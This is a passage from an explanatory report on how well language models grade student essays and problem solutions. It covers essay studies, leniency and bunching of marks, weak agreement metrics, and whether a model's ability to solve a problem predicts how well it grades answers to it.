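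The way the models received the scripts may be part of the reason. Sapkota and Murshed used commercial chat interfaces and tried to grade the whole set at once. Gemini sometimes failed to find the file, and one version produced unacceptable marks until they split the scripts into three batches. Pathak and colleagues used far more detailed mark schemes than most courses have, and in the second round their model went through each script page by page. A class with very similar marks would also lower the correlation, even if the errors were no larger.

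The first set of instructions made the models too harsh, so Sapkota and Murshed wrote a second set that told them to give credit for valid ideas even when the notation or presentation was poor. The error fell for every configuration. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in a student's total fell from 12.66 points to 8.00, but the correlation with the examiners' marks also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. With 28 students, the drop in correlation could be chance. It could also be a real effect of the new instructions, because telling a model to be generous can raise a whole class's marks to about the right level without helping the model decide which students deserve the extra credit.

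## How well does AI marking match examiners on essays?

A grader can check whether each line of a physics derivation follows from the one before, but two psychology essays can reach opposite conclusions and both deserve top marks. The examiner has to judge how well an essay's argument holds together, whether the evidence supports it and how clearly the student writes, then combine those judgments into one mark. Nearly every essay also earns partial credit, and GPT-5.5 was least reliable at grading partial-credit answers on the Olympiad papers.

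Mark schemes help less with essays. Neighbouring levels in a scheme may differ by a single word, such as "good" or "excellent". An experienced examiner has read many essays that colleagues called excellent, but a general model working from instructions has only the word. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, compared recent models with human markers on physics questions, essays and plots. They argue that AI marking is more valid the more directly a grader can tie the marks to stated criteria.

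Examiners agree less with each other on essays, so when an AI grader's mark differs from an examiner's, the examiner's mark may be the outlier.

### Two studies of university essays

Two separate British studies of AI essay marking made the news in 2026, and both found that AI graders give too many middling marks. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, by a team led by the Cambridge psychologist Deborah Talmi, came out in May. In August, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) reported a smaller test on bioscience essays in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, which cites the OpRaise results as earlier research. Times Higher Education covered the August study in *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026).

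The OpRaise team collected 761 psychology essays that 125 students had submitted for real assessments at three universities between 2022 and 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them out of 100. The researchers tried 27 sets of instructions on each model, covering every combination of three choices:

- The model saw no mark scheme, only the grade boundaries, or the full scheme.
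- It learned nothing about the usual spread of marks, or saw the distribution, or saw the distribution with an explicit instruction to correct its bias.
- It gave a mark directly, or worked through the criteria one by one, or chose a degree class first and then a mark within it.

The researchers used 153 of the essays to pick the best instructions for each model. They then averaged the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

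British universities group marks into degree classes. A mark of 70 or more is a first, 60 to 69 an upper second, 50 to 59 a lower second and 40 to 49 a third. The table compares the combined AI marks with the official ones.

| University | Essays | Type of work | Same degree class | Average gap in marks | Quadratic weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | Invigilated exams | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
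| Nottingham | 172 | Exams and coursework | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | Coursework | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The University of Cambridge's press release, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, reports that AI and examiners agreed on degree class around half the time. That figure is the average of the three universities' rates, but most of the essays came from Manchester Metropolitan, and the rate across all 761 essays is about 44%. Even 44% is probably slightly too high, because it includes the 153 essays that the researchers used to choose the AI's instructions.

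The study has no independent second marks for these essays, so it is hard to say how much better a second examiner would have done. According to OpRaise, the kappa at Cambridge is close to what would be expected from two human markers, and the other two kappas are lower.

The researchers suspect that the differences between universities come from the range of grades, which was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan. A narrow range makes it easier to hit the right class, but it normally lowers kappa and rank correlation, and Cambridge had the highest values of both. The type of work may matter more, since essays written from memory in an exam may differ in more obvious ways than coursework that students have had weeks to polish. The study can't separate the effect of the type of work from differences between the universities' courses and examiners.

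OpRaise describes the models as often highly impressive but says none is yet "good enough". It recommends that universities considering an AI grader first test it on their own essays, and that a human always decide the final mark.

Kay and colleagues used 50 first-year essays of about 1,500 words, chosen from 450 to include low, middling and high marks. A single academic had marked each essay. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked the essays on seven criteria, and the researchers combined these marks using the course's weights. They ran each model in four ways. In the first, the model received only the mark scheme and the essay. In the second, it marked all the essays one after another in the same chat. In the other two, it also received examiners' marks, either alone or with their feedback.

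The examiners' average was 66.1. The AI average was higher in seven of the eight runs, by between 1.2 and 7.3 marks, although the smallest of these differences could easily be due to chance. In the remaining run, GPT-5.1 Instant was given only the scheme and the essay, and its average was 3.6 marks below the examiners'. When the same model marked the essays in one continuous chat, its average was 7.3 marks above theirs. That is nearly 11 marks higher than in the other run, a difference of more than a whole degree class. The researchers could not explain the difference, and they did not check whether marks rose as the chat went on.

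AI marks differed more from the examiner's on individual essays than on average, ranging from 24 marks below to 21 above. Times Higher Education reported a gap of 40 marks on one essay, but that was for a single criterion, organisation. Kay and colleagues conclude that language models "cannot, and should not, be relied upon for assigning grades" to extended written work. They also advise students against using the models to predict their own marks. OpenAI had already released newer models by the time they submitted the paper.

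### Leniency and bunching

Leniency got the most attention, but both studies also found that the AI marks bunched towards the middle of the scale, which is harder to notice and correct. In an invented class of seven students with an average mark of 62, a lenient AI grader adds five marks to every essay, while one that bunches marks halves each essay's distance from the average.

| Examiner | Lenient grader | Bunching grader |
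|---|---|---|
| 38 (fail) | 43 (third) | 50 (lower second) |
| 52 (lower second) | 57 (lower second) | 57 (lower second) |
| 58 (lower second) | 63 (upper second) | 60 (upper second) |
| 62 (upper second) | 67 (upper second) | 62 (upper second) |
| 66 (upper second) | 71 (first) | 64 (upper second) |
| 74 (first) | 79 (first) | 68 (upper second) |
| 84 (first) | 89 (first) | 73 (first) |
| **Average: 62** | **Average: 67** | **Average: 62** |

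By several measures the two graders perform about equally well. The mean absolute difference is 5.0 marks for the lenient grader and 5.4 for the bunching grader. Each gives four of the seven students the right class and ranks all seven in the correct order. A university that compared only class averages would detect the lenient grader's error but approve the bunching grader.

The bunching grader barely changes the middle student's mark, but it takes 11 marks off the best student and lowers another student from a first to an upper second. It also gives the weakest student a comfortable pass, so that student gets no warning that the work is failing.

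On the real essays, the OpRaise team found that every AI system, on average, gave several marks fewer than the examiners to an essay they had marked 75, and several more to an essay they had marked 50. AI and human marks matched in the upper 50s to low 60s. This bunching towards the middle therefore does least harm around 60, the boundary between a lower and an upper second, and more harm to students near a first or a fail. Telling the models about the bunching did not eliminate it.

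Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect AI grader, because an essay with a very high mark has often had some luck with its examiner. Suppose the class average is 62 and the examiners' marks have a reliability of 0.70, the plausible figure for essays used earlier. Then a second examiner, just as good as the first, would on average give the essays marked 75

$$62 + 0.70 \times (75 - 62) \approx 71$$

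and the essays marked 50 about 54. So a gap of around four marks at each end is no evidence of bunching.

The gaps in the bioscience study are much too large for this explanation. In the statistical model that Kay and colleagues fitted, an essay given 50 by the examiner would get about 66 from the AI grader, and one given 80 would get about 67, so a 30-mark difference shrinks to one. The researchers take this as a sign that the AI marks reflect quality but don't separate strong and weak essays enough. A one-mark difference hardly supports the claim that they reflect quality, though the estimate pools all the criteria and all eight runs, and some of those may have done better.

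Comparing the spread of the two sets of marks is a cleaner test, because a second examiner's marks should be about as spread out as the first's. OpRaise reports a compression score, where 1.0 means the AI's marks are as spread out as the examiners'. The scores ranged from 0.47, for Gemini on the Cambridge essays, to 0.82, for Claude on the Nottingham essays. If the score is a ratio of standard deviations, a grader with no random error would score $\sqrt{0.70}$, or about 0.84, because its marks would lack the examiners' noise. So 0.82 isn't alarming, but at 0.47 the marks are bunched together more than the missing noise would explain.

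One might hope to fix bunched marks by stretching them back out. That works perfectly in the invented class, where the ranking is right. It works badly when the ranking is poor, because stretching enlarges the errors too. If the stretched AI marks have the same average and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ as the examiners' marks, and the correlation between them is $r$, then

$$\text{average squared gap} = 2\sigma^2(1 - r)$$

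Giving every student the class average produces an average squared gap of $\sigma^2$. Stretched marks produce the same gap when the correlation $r$ is 0.5, which is roughly the Nottingham figure. At Manchester Metropolitan, where the rank correlation was 0.36, stretched marks would probably be further from the examiners' marks than the class average would be. A grader that can't tell essays apart very well keeps its average error down by staying near the middle, so bunching may partly result from weak judgement.

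### School essays and public datasets

Most research on AI essay marking uses public collections of essays that already have human marks. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. Agreement between AI and human marks, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Many values fell below 0.70, the preferred minimum in a 2012 Educational Testing Service report. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so the range partly reflects older models. It also reflects differences in reporting, since some researchers published only their best result and others published dozens.

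The most widely used collection is ASAP, a set of American school essays released for a competition in 2012. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) is mainly about marking interviews, but it includes a test on two ASAP essay questions, one for grade 7 and one for grade 10. It used several AI agents built on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers gave the model instructions and three sample essays, one weak, one middling and one strong, but did not train it on marked essays.

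| ASAP question | Instructed model | Model trained on marked essays | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 7, about 250 words | 0.638 | 0.749 | below 0.638 |
| Grade 10, about 650 words | 0.663 | 0.658 | below 0.663 |

The figures are kappas. On both questions, the instructed model agreed with the human marks better than the two human raters agreed with each other. As the earlier calculation showed, greater consistency alone can produce this result. Training still brought a clear advantage on the grade 7 question, although the paper calls the instructed model's result there "competitive". The essays have been public for more than a decade, so a recent model may have been trained on some of them.

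Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five freely downloadable models on ASAP 2.0, a newer and much larger collection of 24,728 persuasive essays by students in grades 6 to 10. They, too, gave the models only instructions. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, reached a kappa of 0.60 and gave 47% of the essays exactly the human mark on a scale from 1 to 6. The study doesn't report agreement between human markers for comparison.

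None of the five models was lenient on these essays. Llama 3.1 70B came closest to the human average, marking 0.05 below it with the full mark scheme and 0.39 below it with only the scale. The other four were stricter. On a separate collection of essays by learners of English, where the models scored each aspect of the writing, Llama's grammar marks were a full point lower than the human raters' on a five-point scale. The human raters may have made allowances for students writing in a second language, while the model had no instructions to do so.

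Kucia and colleagues recommend measuring such offsets on a small set of human-marked essays and correcting for them. For grammar, five essays were usually enough to detect the offset. This is a practical way to correct leniency or harshness, but a constant correction does not spread out bunched marks.

### What an AI grader can offer

Examiners take so long to mark essays that students rarely get a mark on a practice essay or a draft. An AI grader could return one almost immediately, and OpRaise points out that universities could put the hours saved into small-group teaching or oral exams. But the usefulness of a quick mark depends on its accuracy, and Kay and colleagues found their models inadequate for giving students quick marks on practice essays and drafts.

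An AI grader can also apply the same criteria to everyone. On courses with hundreds of students, several examiners usually divide the essays, so a student's mark depends partly on who reads the work. Using a single model with fixed instructions removes that source of luck, at least if it marks each essay in a fresh chat. Different models also agree fairly well with each other. In the OpRaise study, kappa was above 0.74 for every pair of models, higher than the kappa between the combined AI marks and the examiners' marks at any of the three universities. But all three models chose the same degree class for only 56% of essays, so the choice of model would still matter to many students.

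AI models may apply their criteria consistently, but those criteria aren't necessarily the right ones. In the OpRaise study, all else being equal, AI marks rose with an essay's length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and use of linking words. These effects were small, but the examiners' marks showed almost no such relationship. Because the models share these tendencies to some extent, averaging their marks can't remove them. In the ASAP 2.0 school essays, however, marks correlated more strongly with word count for the human raters (0.71) than for Llama 3.1 70B (0.47).

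The best argument for AI marking is that an AI grader sometimes agrees with an examiner about as well as another examiner would. The ASAP results and the kappa of 0.61 at Cambridge both support this. Where agreement is that close, an AI grader could be a cheap second marker on courses that now have only one, and essays with a large gap between the two marks could go to another human. OpRaise describes this as a promising use. The AI grader can be much less reliable in this role than if it marked alone, because a human still reads every essay.

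### What "within one point" leaves out

Companies that sell AI graders often make the second-examiner argument with a different measure. In November 2026, CoGrader announced that its AI grader had scored 98.3% of 1,764 responses to Texas school tests within one point of the official score (EdTech Chronicle, *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point of TEA*, 2026). The company's chief executive defended the measure by saying that Texas uses it for its own human raters.

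The announcement doesn't give the scales, and being within one point means little on a short scale. If a question is worth two marks, a grader that gives every answer 1 without reading it will be within one point every time. In the invented table of 100 answers near the start, the AI grader was within one point on all 100 but gave 28 of them the wrong mark.

The company's exact agreement was 80.4%. Subtracting this from the headline figure of 98.3% leaves about 316 responses that were treated as successes although the AI grader was one point out. One point is half the marks on a two-mark question. The headline figure also doesn't show whether the errors favoured the student.

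Agreement within one point is a weak measure even on a longer scale, because a model can do well on it while giving most essays the wrong mark. On the six-point ASAP 2.0 scale, Llama 3.1 70B was wrong on 53% of essays, with a mean absolute difference of 0.60. If it gave whole marks, as instructed, at most about 7% of its marks can have been off by two or more points, because a larger share would push the mean above 0.60. It was therefore within one point on at least about 93% of essays.

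## Does a model grade better on problems it can solve?

A teaching assistant who can't solve a problem will probably grade answers to it badly unless someone supplies the solution. It seems reasonable to expect the same of a language model. If this is true of models, a teacher could decide which questions to give an AI grader by first asking the model to solve them.

A direct way to test whether a model grades better on problems it can solve is to sort problems into those it solves and those it doesn't, then compare its grading on the two groups. Comparing different models can't settle the question, because a model that solves more problems is usually also newer and better at following instructions, and either could improve its grading. Two studies have run something like the single-model test and found a strong link between solving a problem and grading it well, but the analysis in each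 could have produced that result even if there were no link.

### Thirty physics problems

*Using AI Large Language Models for Grading in Education* (Mok, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) used 30 undergraduate problems from courses at University College London, ten each in classical mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics. Using students' work would have required their consent, so the researchers had GPT-4 write three solutions to each problem. Four graduate students marked all 90 solutions with a mark scheme, and the average of their marks was the reference score.

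GPT-4 itself, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, then marked the same solutions, first without the mark scheme and then with it. Each model marked every solution several times, and the researchers averaged the results.

All four models were too generous when they graded blind. One problem asked for the electric field at a point directly above one end of a line of charge. All the charge lies to one side of that point, so the field has a sideways component, but one of GPT-4's solutions assumed that this component cancelled out. In the blind trials that Mok and colleagues quote, GPT-4 and Claude each gave this solution 13 of the 14 marks, and GPT-4o gave it 11. With the mark scheme, GPT-4 gave it 4, but Claude still gave it 11.

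GPT-4 had written the solutions, so each human mark also measured how well GPT-4 had solved the problem. Mok and colleagues subtracted the human mark from GPT-4's mark and correlated the difference with the human mark. In blind grading the correlation was −0.66, so the worse GPT-4's solution was, the more GPT-4 tended to over-mark it. With the mark scheme it was only −0.12. The researchers took this as some evidence that GPT-4 grades badly where it can't solve the problem, and that with a mark scheme its grading no longer depends on whether it can.

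### Why the correlation was almost bound to be negative

The human mark appears twice in this comparison, once on its own and once in the difference. If $x$ is the human mark and $y$ is the AI mark, both as percentages, over-marking is $y - x$. A grader that gave every solution 80% without reading it would over-mark a solution worth 20% by 60 points and under-mark a perfect one by 20. Its over-marking would always be $80 - x$, which has a correlation of exactly −1 with $x$. By the logic of the UCL analysis, this would be the strongest possible evidence that grading depends on solving, even though this grader neither solves the problems nor assesses the solutions.

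GPT-4 was much better than that, but the same arithmetic applies. The line that best fits its blind marks is

$$y = 0.56x + 42$$

Subtracting $x$ from both sides gives

$$y - x = -0.44x + 42$$

which is the line Mok and colleagues report for over-marking. The slope of −0.44 is just 0.56 minus 1. It means that GPT-4's mark rose by only 5.6 points for every 10-point rise in the human mark, so a solution worth 50% got about 70% and a perfect one about 98%.

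The correlation adds nothing new either. If $b$ is the slope of the AI marks against the human marks and $r$ is the correlation between them, then

$$\text{corr}(y-x,\,x) = \frac{b-1}{\sqrt{b^2/r^2 - 2b + 1}}$$

With $b = 0.56$ and $r = 0.75$, this comes to −0.67, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding. Any grader whose marks rise too slowly will produce a negative correlation, whatever the reason. The AI graders that bunched essay marks towards the middle would produce one too, even though grading those essays didn't involve solving a problem.

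Examiner error lowers the slope slightly further. If the four graduate students marked a solution too low, the error both lowered its human mark and raised GPT-4's apparent over-marking.

The other three AI graders are a useful check because they did not write the solutions. The slopes below come from the fitted lines in the UCL paper, and the correlations for those three graders are calculated with the formula above.

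| AI grader | Slope, blind | Correlation, blind | Slope, with mark scheme | Correlation, with mark scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (wrote the solutions) | −0.44 | −0.66 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.63 | −0.87 | −0.36 | −0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.63 | −0.77 | −0.50 | −0.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.70 | −0.89 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

The slope was shallowest for GPT-4, the only grader whose own problem-solving the human marks measured. If the slope reflected a grader's weakness at solving the problems, we would expect it to be steepest for GPT-4. The four models may have struggled with many of the same problems, which would make GPT-4's results a rough guide to what the others could solve. But then the analysis can't distinguish a model's inability to solve a problem from the problem's difficulty, or either from leniency.

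The flat line with the mark scheme is also less informative than it looks. Over-marking and under-marking can cancel out, and GPT-4 did under-mark some good solutions when it had the scheme. One problem asked for the acceleration of a mass $m$ hanging from a rope wound round a disk of mass $M$. The scheme gave

$$a = \frac{mg}{m + \frac{1}{2}M}$$

and GPT-4's own earlier solution had

$$a = \frac{2}{M}\cdot\frac{mgM}{M+2m}$$

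One line of algebra shows that these are equal, but GPT-4 judged the final expressions incorrect and gave the solution 2 marks out of 7. So its grading still depended on how well it could do the mathematics, even when it had the answer. The mark scheme removed nearly all of GPT-4's leniency, but the correlation between its marks and the human ones rose only from 0.75 to 0.80.

Mok and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation, which is that GPT-4 would have produced the same pattern if it had marked every solution as good, however well it could solve the problem. To test for this, they suggest having other models write solutions and looking for problems that GPT-4 solves well and another model solves badly. If GPT-4 gave the bad solutions low marks, it couldn't be marking every solution as good.

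This would be a good control for leniency, but testing whether GPT-4 grades worse on problems it can't solve would also require good and bad solutions to those problems.

The raw marks are public, so anyone could run a partial check without new solutions. GPT-4 wrote three solutions to each problem, and some were presumably better than others. Its general ability to solve a problem is the same for all three, so if it over-marks the worst solution more than the best, that ability can't explain the difference.

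*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up from the same physics department. In it, several models marked GPT-4o's solutions to 18 of the original 30 problems, so every grader except GPT-4o was marking another model's work. But blind grading, where solving ability ought to matter most, was so unreliable in early tests that the researchers dropped it from all later ones.

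In the follow-up, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro solved the text problems almost perfectly, which left hardly any unsolved problems to compare with the solved ones. The models still had trouble assigning partial credit to flawed work, so their grading errors can't be mainly due to not knowing how to do the physics.

### Marking its own mistakes

GPT-4 was marking its own work at UCL, and models may favour their own answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed each model pairs of anonymous answers to the same question, one of them its own, and asked which was better. When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time on competition mathematics and 73% on factual questions.

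When a model seems to favour its own wrong answer to a question, it may simply be unable to recognise wrong answers to that question, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the model's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The models often chose that one too. On average, this accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. That average is probably too high, because some models preferred other models' wrong answers to their own, which counts as a reduction of more than 100%.

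Certain models still showed some favouritism towards their own answers. On 20 mathematics questions that Qwen2.5-72B had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer an average 54% probability of being the better one, compared with about 34% for a wrong answer from another model. Roytburg and colleagues tested GPT-4 only on summaries of news articles, where it favoured its own inferior summaries less than those of other models. Judging summaries is very different from grading physics, but this result gives no particular reason to attribute the UCL results to self-preference.

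The experiment also fits the idea that models judge answers badly on questions they can't solve. But its control comparison covers only questions the model had failed, so it can't show whether the model would have judged other models' answers better on questions it had solved.

### Eight hundred worked solutions

*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) made that comparison directly. It used an earliest-error task, in which the grader must name the first wrong step in a worked solution or say there is none. The 800 problems came from ProcessBench, a public collection in which human annotators have located the errors. Half were school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, and half were harder competition problems from the MATH dataset.

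GPT-4 and GPT-5 tried to solve each problem and, separately, graded the worked solution that came with it. They did each task three times. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Model and problems | Problems solved | Grading accuracy, solved problems | Grading accuracy, unsolved problems | Grading accuracy, correct solutions | Grading accuracy, flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
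| GPT-4, GSM8K | 94.9 | 48.6 | 6.6 | 91.2 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5, GSM8K | 97.4 | 50.2 | 16.1 | 97.1 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4, MATH | 29.8 | 61.5 | 23.0 | 72.9 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5, MATH | 30.5 | 70.5 | 24.6 | 87.4 | 7.4 |

Grading accuracy was 34 to 46 points higher on problems the same model had solved. Zhang and colleagues conclude that solving a problem is strongly associated with grading it correctly, but caution that the problem's difficulty could affect both.

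In the last two columns, accuracy was 73% to 97% on correct solutions and only 5% to 10% on flawed ones, so a model's score on any group of problems depended mostly on how many of the solutions it graded were correct. If the problems a model solved came with correct solutions more often, it would score higher on them without being any better at grading them.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of correct solutions and finds the first error in 5% of flawed ones, regardless of whether it can solve the problem. Suppose also that 70% of the problems it solves come with a correct solution, against 25% of those it doesn't. Its grading accuracy would be

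$$0.70 \times 90\% + 0.30 \times 5\% = 64.5\%$$

on solved problems and

$$0.25 \times 90\% + 0.75 \times 5\% \approx 26.3\%$$

on unsolved ones. That is a gap of 38 points, well within the range that Zhang and colleagues found, from a grader whose ability to solve has no effect on its grading.

Language models wrote the ProcessBench solutions, and they will often have failed on the same problems as GPT-4. The share of incorrect solutions is therefore likely to be higher among the problems GPT-4 can't solve.

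The published figures for GPT-5 on MATH show that the mix of correct and flawed solutions must have differed between the problems it solved and those it didn't. Its overall grading accuracy was 38.6%, which implies that about 39% of the worked solutions were correct. If that share had been the same among the problems GPT-5 solved, its grading accuracy on them would have been only about 54%, even if it had recognised every correct solution and all its successes on flawed solutions had been on those problems. Its actual accuracy on them was 70.5%.

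So at least 56% of the problems GPT-5 solved must have come with correct solutions, compared with at most 32% of the problems it didn't solve. Given GPT-5's average accuracy on correct and flawed solutions, that difference would by itself produce a gap of about 19 points in grading accuracy. If the shares were 79% and 22%, the difference would produce the whole 46-point gap. Zhang and colleagues have published their data, so someone could check how much of the gap this explains by comparing solved with unsolved problems among the correct solutions alone, and then among the flawed ones.

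The GSM8K results are also limited because the models solved almost every problem. Over the three runs, GPT-4 failed about 61 attempts and GPT-5 about 31, or roughly 20 and 10 problems per run. GPT-4 graded correctly in four of its 61 cases and GPT-5 in five of its 31. The paper's confidence intervals treat the three runs as independent, but the runs repeat the same problems, so the estimates are less precise than they appear.

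The scoring also shows signs of error. GPT-5's solving accuracy of 30.5% on MATH is hard to believe. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a dozen freely downloadable models on a different sample from the same set, and all solved between 60% and 97%, including some with only 7 billion parameters. GPT-5 also scored less than a point above GPT-4, a much weaker model. A checker that rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form could have caused this, though that is a guess. If many of the "unsolved" problems were really solved, the comparison doesn't separate problems the model could solve from those it couldn't.

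Scoring may also partly explain the very low accuracy on flawed solutions. ProcessBench numbers the steps of a solution from zero. In one solution, to a problem about tan 315°, the annotators placed the error at step 2, which wrongly claimed that sine is positive and cosine negative in the fourth quadrant. GPT-4 quoted the same claim and correctly explained the mistake, but placed it at step 3, so its answer counted as a failure. If GPT-4 often counted from one, it would have failed on many flawed solutions despite finding the error, while its accuracy on correct solutions would have been unaffected.

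Some mismatches are different. In a GSM8K problem about counting good days in a month, GPT-4 pointed to a real arithmetic mistake at step 5, but the annotators had found an earlier one at step 2.

### A right answer beside a wrong one

An experiment can avoid the uneven mix of right and wrong answers by giving the grader one of each for every question and asking which is better. The mix is then the same for solved and unsolved problems, and a grader that guesses will be right half the time. Sun and colleagues used this design with questions from MATH and two multiple-choice sets, MMLU-Pro (university subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

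They report how often each model chose wrongly on questions it had solved, but not on questions it had failed. The second figure follows from the others. If $S$ is the share of questions solved, $J$ the overall accuracy of the choices and $J_s$ the accuracy on solved questions, then accuracy on unsolved questions is

$$J_u = \frac{J - S\,J_s}{1 - S}$$

Qwen2.5-7B, for example, solved 66.0% of the MATH questions. It chose correctly on 66.8% of all the questions and 66.3% of those it had solved, which implies about 68% of those it had failed. It therefore chose no better on questions it had solved.

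The table gives the same calculation for all four general-purpose models. Each cell lists accuracy on solved questions, then on unsolved questions. The two R1-Distill models learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% / 57% | 66% / 68% | 56% / 49% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 72% / 50% | 85% / 72% | 53% / 36% |
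| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% / 59% | 75% / 68% | 63% / 51% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 83% / 60% | 93% / 94% | 76% / 42% |

Grading accuracy was higher on solved questions in ten of the twelve comparisons, and the average difference across all twelve was about 13 points. This is better evidence for a link between solving and grading than either the UCL correlation or the ProcessBench comparison. It also suggests a much smaller effect than 34 to 46 points, although the tasks are too different to compare directly.

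The effect varied greatly by subject. R1-Distill-32B's grading score was 34 points lower on the GPQA questions it couldn't solve than on those it could. The score didn't drop on MATH, but that result is imprecise because the model failed only about 45 MATH questions.

Two of the GPQA figures for unsolved questions are well below 50%, which is worse than guessing. A model that works out a wrong answer may choose the candidate answer that matches its own, and two wrong answers to a multiple-choice question will often be the same. Wrong answers are less likely to match on MATH, where there are no options to choose from. Some responses may also have ended without a usable verdict, which would lower the scores.

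Sun and colleagues focused more on the opposite failure, in which a model solves a question but misjudges an answer to it. In one of their questions, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of $y = 3f(2x) + 1$, and the task is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on $y = f(x)$. Substituting gives $7 = 3f(8) + 1$, so $f(8) = 2$, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this correctly. But when choosing between two answers, it praised one that halved the 4 instead of doubling it and got a sum of 4, and it rejected the correct answer.

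The model apparently didn't use its ability to solve questions when judging answers. Sun and colleagues therefore trained it to solve each question before judging, with rewards for a correct solution and a correct verdict. Among the questions it solved, the share it misjudged fell from 37% to 21%. Rewarding only the verdict lowered the share to 30%, while rewarding only the solution raised it to 45%. Solving seems to help when the model bases its verdict on its solution, but practice at solving doesn't seem to help by itself.

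A grader can also find an error and still give too many marks. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of AI grading on human solutions, describes this in two worked cases and attributes the over-marking less to missed errors than to a scoring policy that differs from the examiners'. Mok and colleagues had already seen this in physics solutions, where a model sometimes noted a mistake and took off almost nothing for it. Over-marking is therefore poor evidence that a model couldn't have solved the problem.

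### Solving mistakes during grading

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, came closest to showing that failing to solve a problem causes a model to misgrade answers to it. They had 15 models answer 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model blind-grade a sample of answers from all 15. They analysed correct and flawed answers separately, so an uneven mix of the two could not distort the results.

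As the questions got harder, the models accepted correct answers less often, but their success at rejecting wrong answers showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues explain the drop using what the models wrote while grading. A model often solved the question itself and compared the answer with its own solution. On hard questions that solution was more often wrong, so the model rejected correct answers. Of these false rejections on hard questions, 39.1% contained a mistake in the model's own solution. Another AI model checked for the mistakes, so the figure is approximate, and most of the false rejections remain unexplained.

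This is almost the reverse of the UCL account, in which a model that couldn't solve the problem was too generous. The two may be compatible, because a grader that has made a mistake will tend to accept answers containing the same mistake and reject answers without it. At UCL, GPT-4 was marking its own solutions, so its mistakes when grading would often have matched the mistakes in those solutions. The same weakness could lead a model to mark down a student's correct answer.

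Grading accuracy also depended on which model wrote the wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. Weaker models tended to contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes, while stronger ones could build a consistent argument on an early mistake. Studies that use answers from different models may therefore find quite different grading accuracy, and their results may not match how the grader would perform on students' work.

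Zhou and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by averaging the success of all 15 models on it. Their trend therefore applies to questions that are hard for models in general, which aren't quite the same as questions a particular grader can't solve. They do cite *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025), which found that a grader's performance differs markedly depending on whether it can answer the question.

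### Separating ability from difficulty

A hard problem may be hard to grade even for a model that can solve it, because the correct solutions are long and the errors subtle. To remove this effect, researchers need to have several models grade the same answers to problems that only some of the models can solve. They can then compare the grades from models that can solve a problem with the grades from models that can't.

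The models will also differ in general grading skill and in leniency, so the comparison has to include problems that only model A can solve and problems that only model B can solve. Suppose both models grade the same flawed answers to all of these problems. The invented figures below are the shares of those answers that each model rejects.

| Grader | Problems only A can solve | Problems only B can solve |
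|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% |
| Model B | 60% | 50% |

Model A grades 30 points more accurately on problems it can solve than on those it can't, while model B grades 10 points less accurately on problems it can solve. Comparing the models on the same answers separates the effect of being able to solve a problem from how easy its answers are to grade. A leads by 20 points on the problems only A can solve and ties with B on the problems only B can solve. If being able to solve a problem helps both models equally, it raises grading accuracy by 10 points, which is half the difference between A's leads on the two sets. Under the same assumption, A is 10 points better at grading in general, and the problems only A can solve are 20 points easier to grade.

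With more models and answers, the same comparison becomes a regression:

$$g_{ma} = \alpha_m + \beta_a + \gamma\, s_{mp} + \varepsilon_{ma}$$

Here $g_{ma}$ is 1 if model $m$ grades answer $a$ correctly and 0 otherwise. Answer $a$ is a response to problem $p$, and $s_{mp}$ is the share of several attempts in which the model solves that problem. The term $\alpha_m$ accounts for the model's general skill and leniency, $\beta_a$ for how hard the answer is to grade, and $\varepsilon_{ma}$ is the residual. The quantity of interest is $\gamma$, the gain in grading accuracy from being able to solve the problem.

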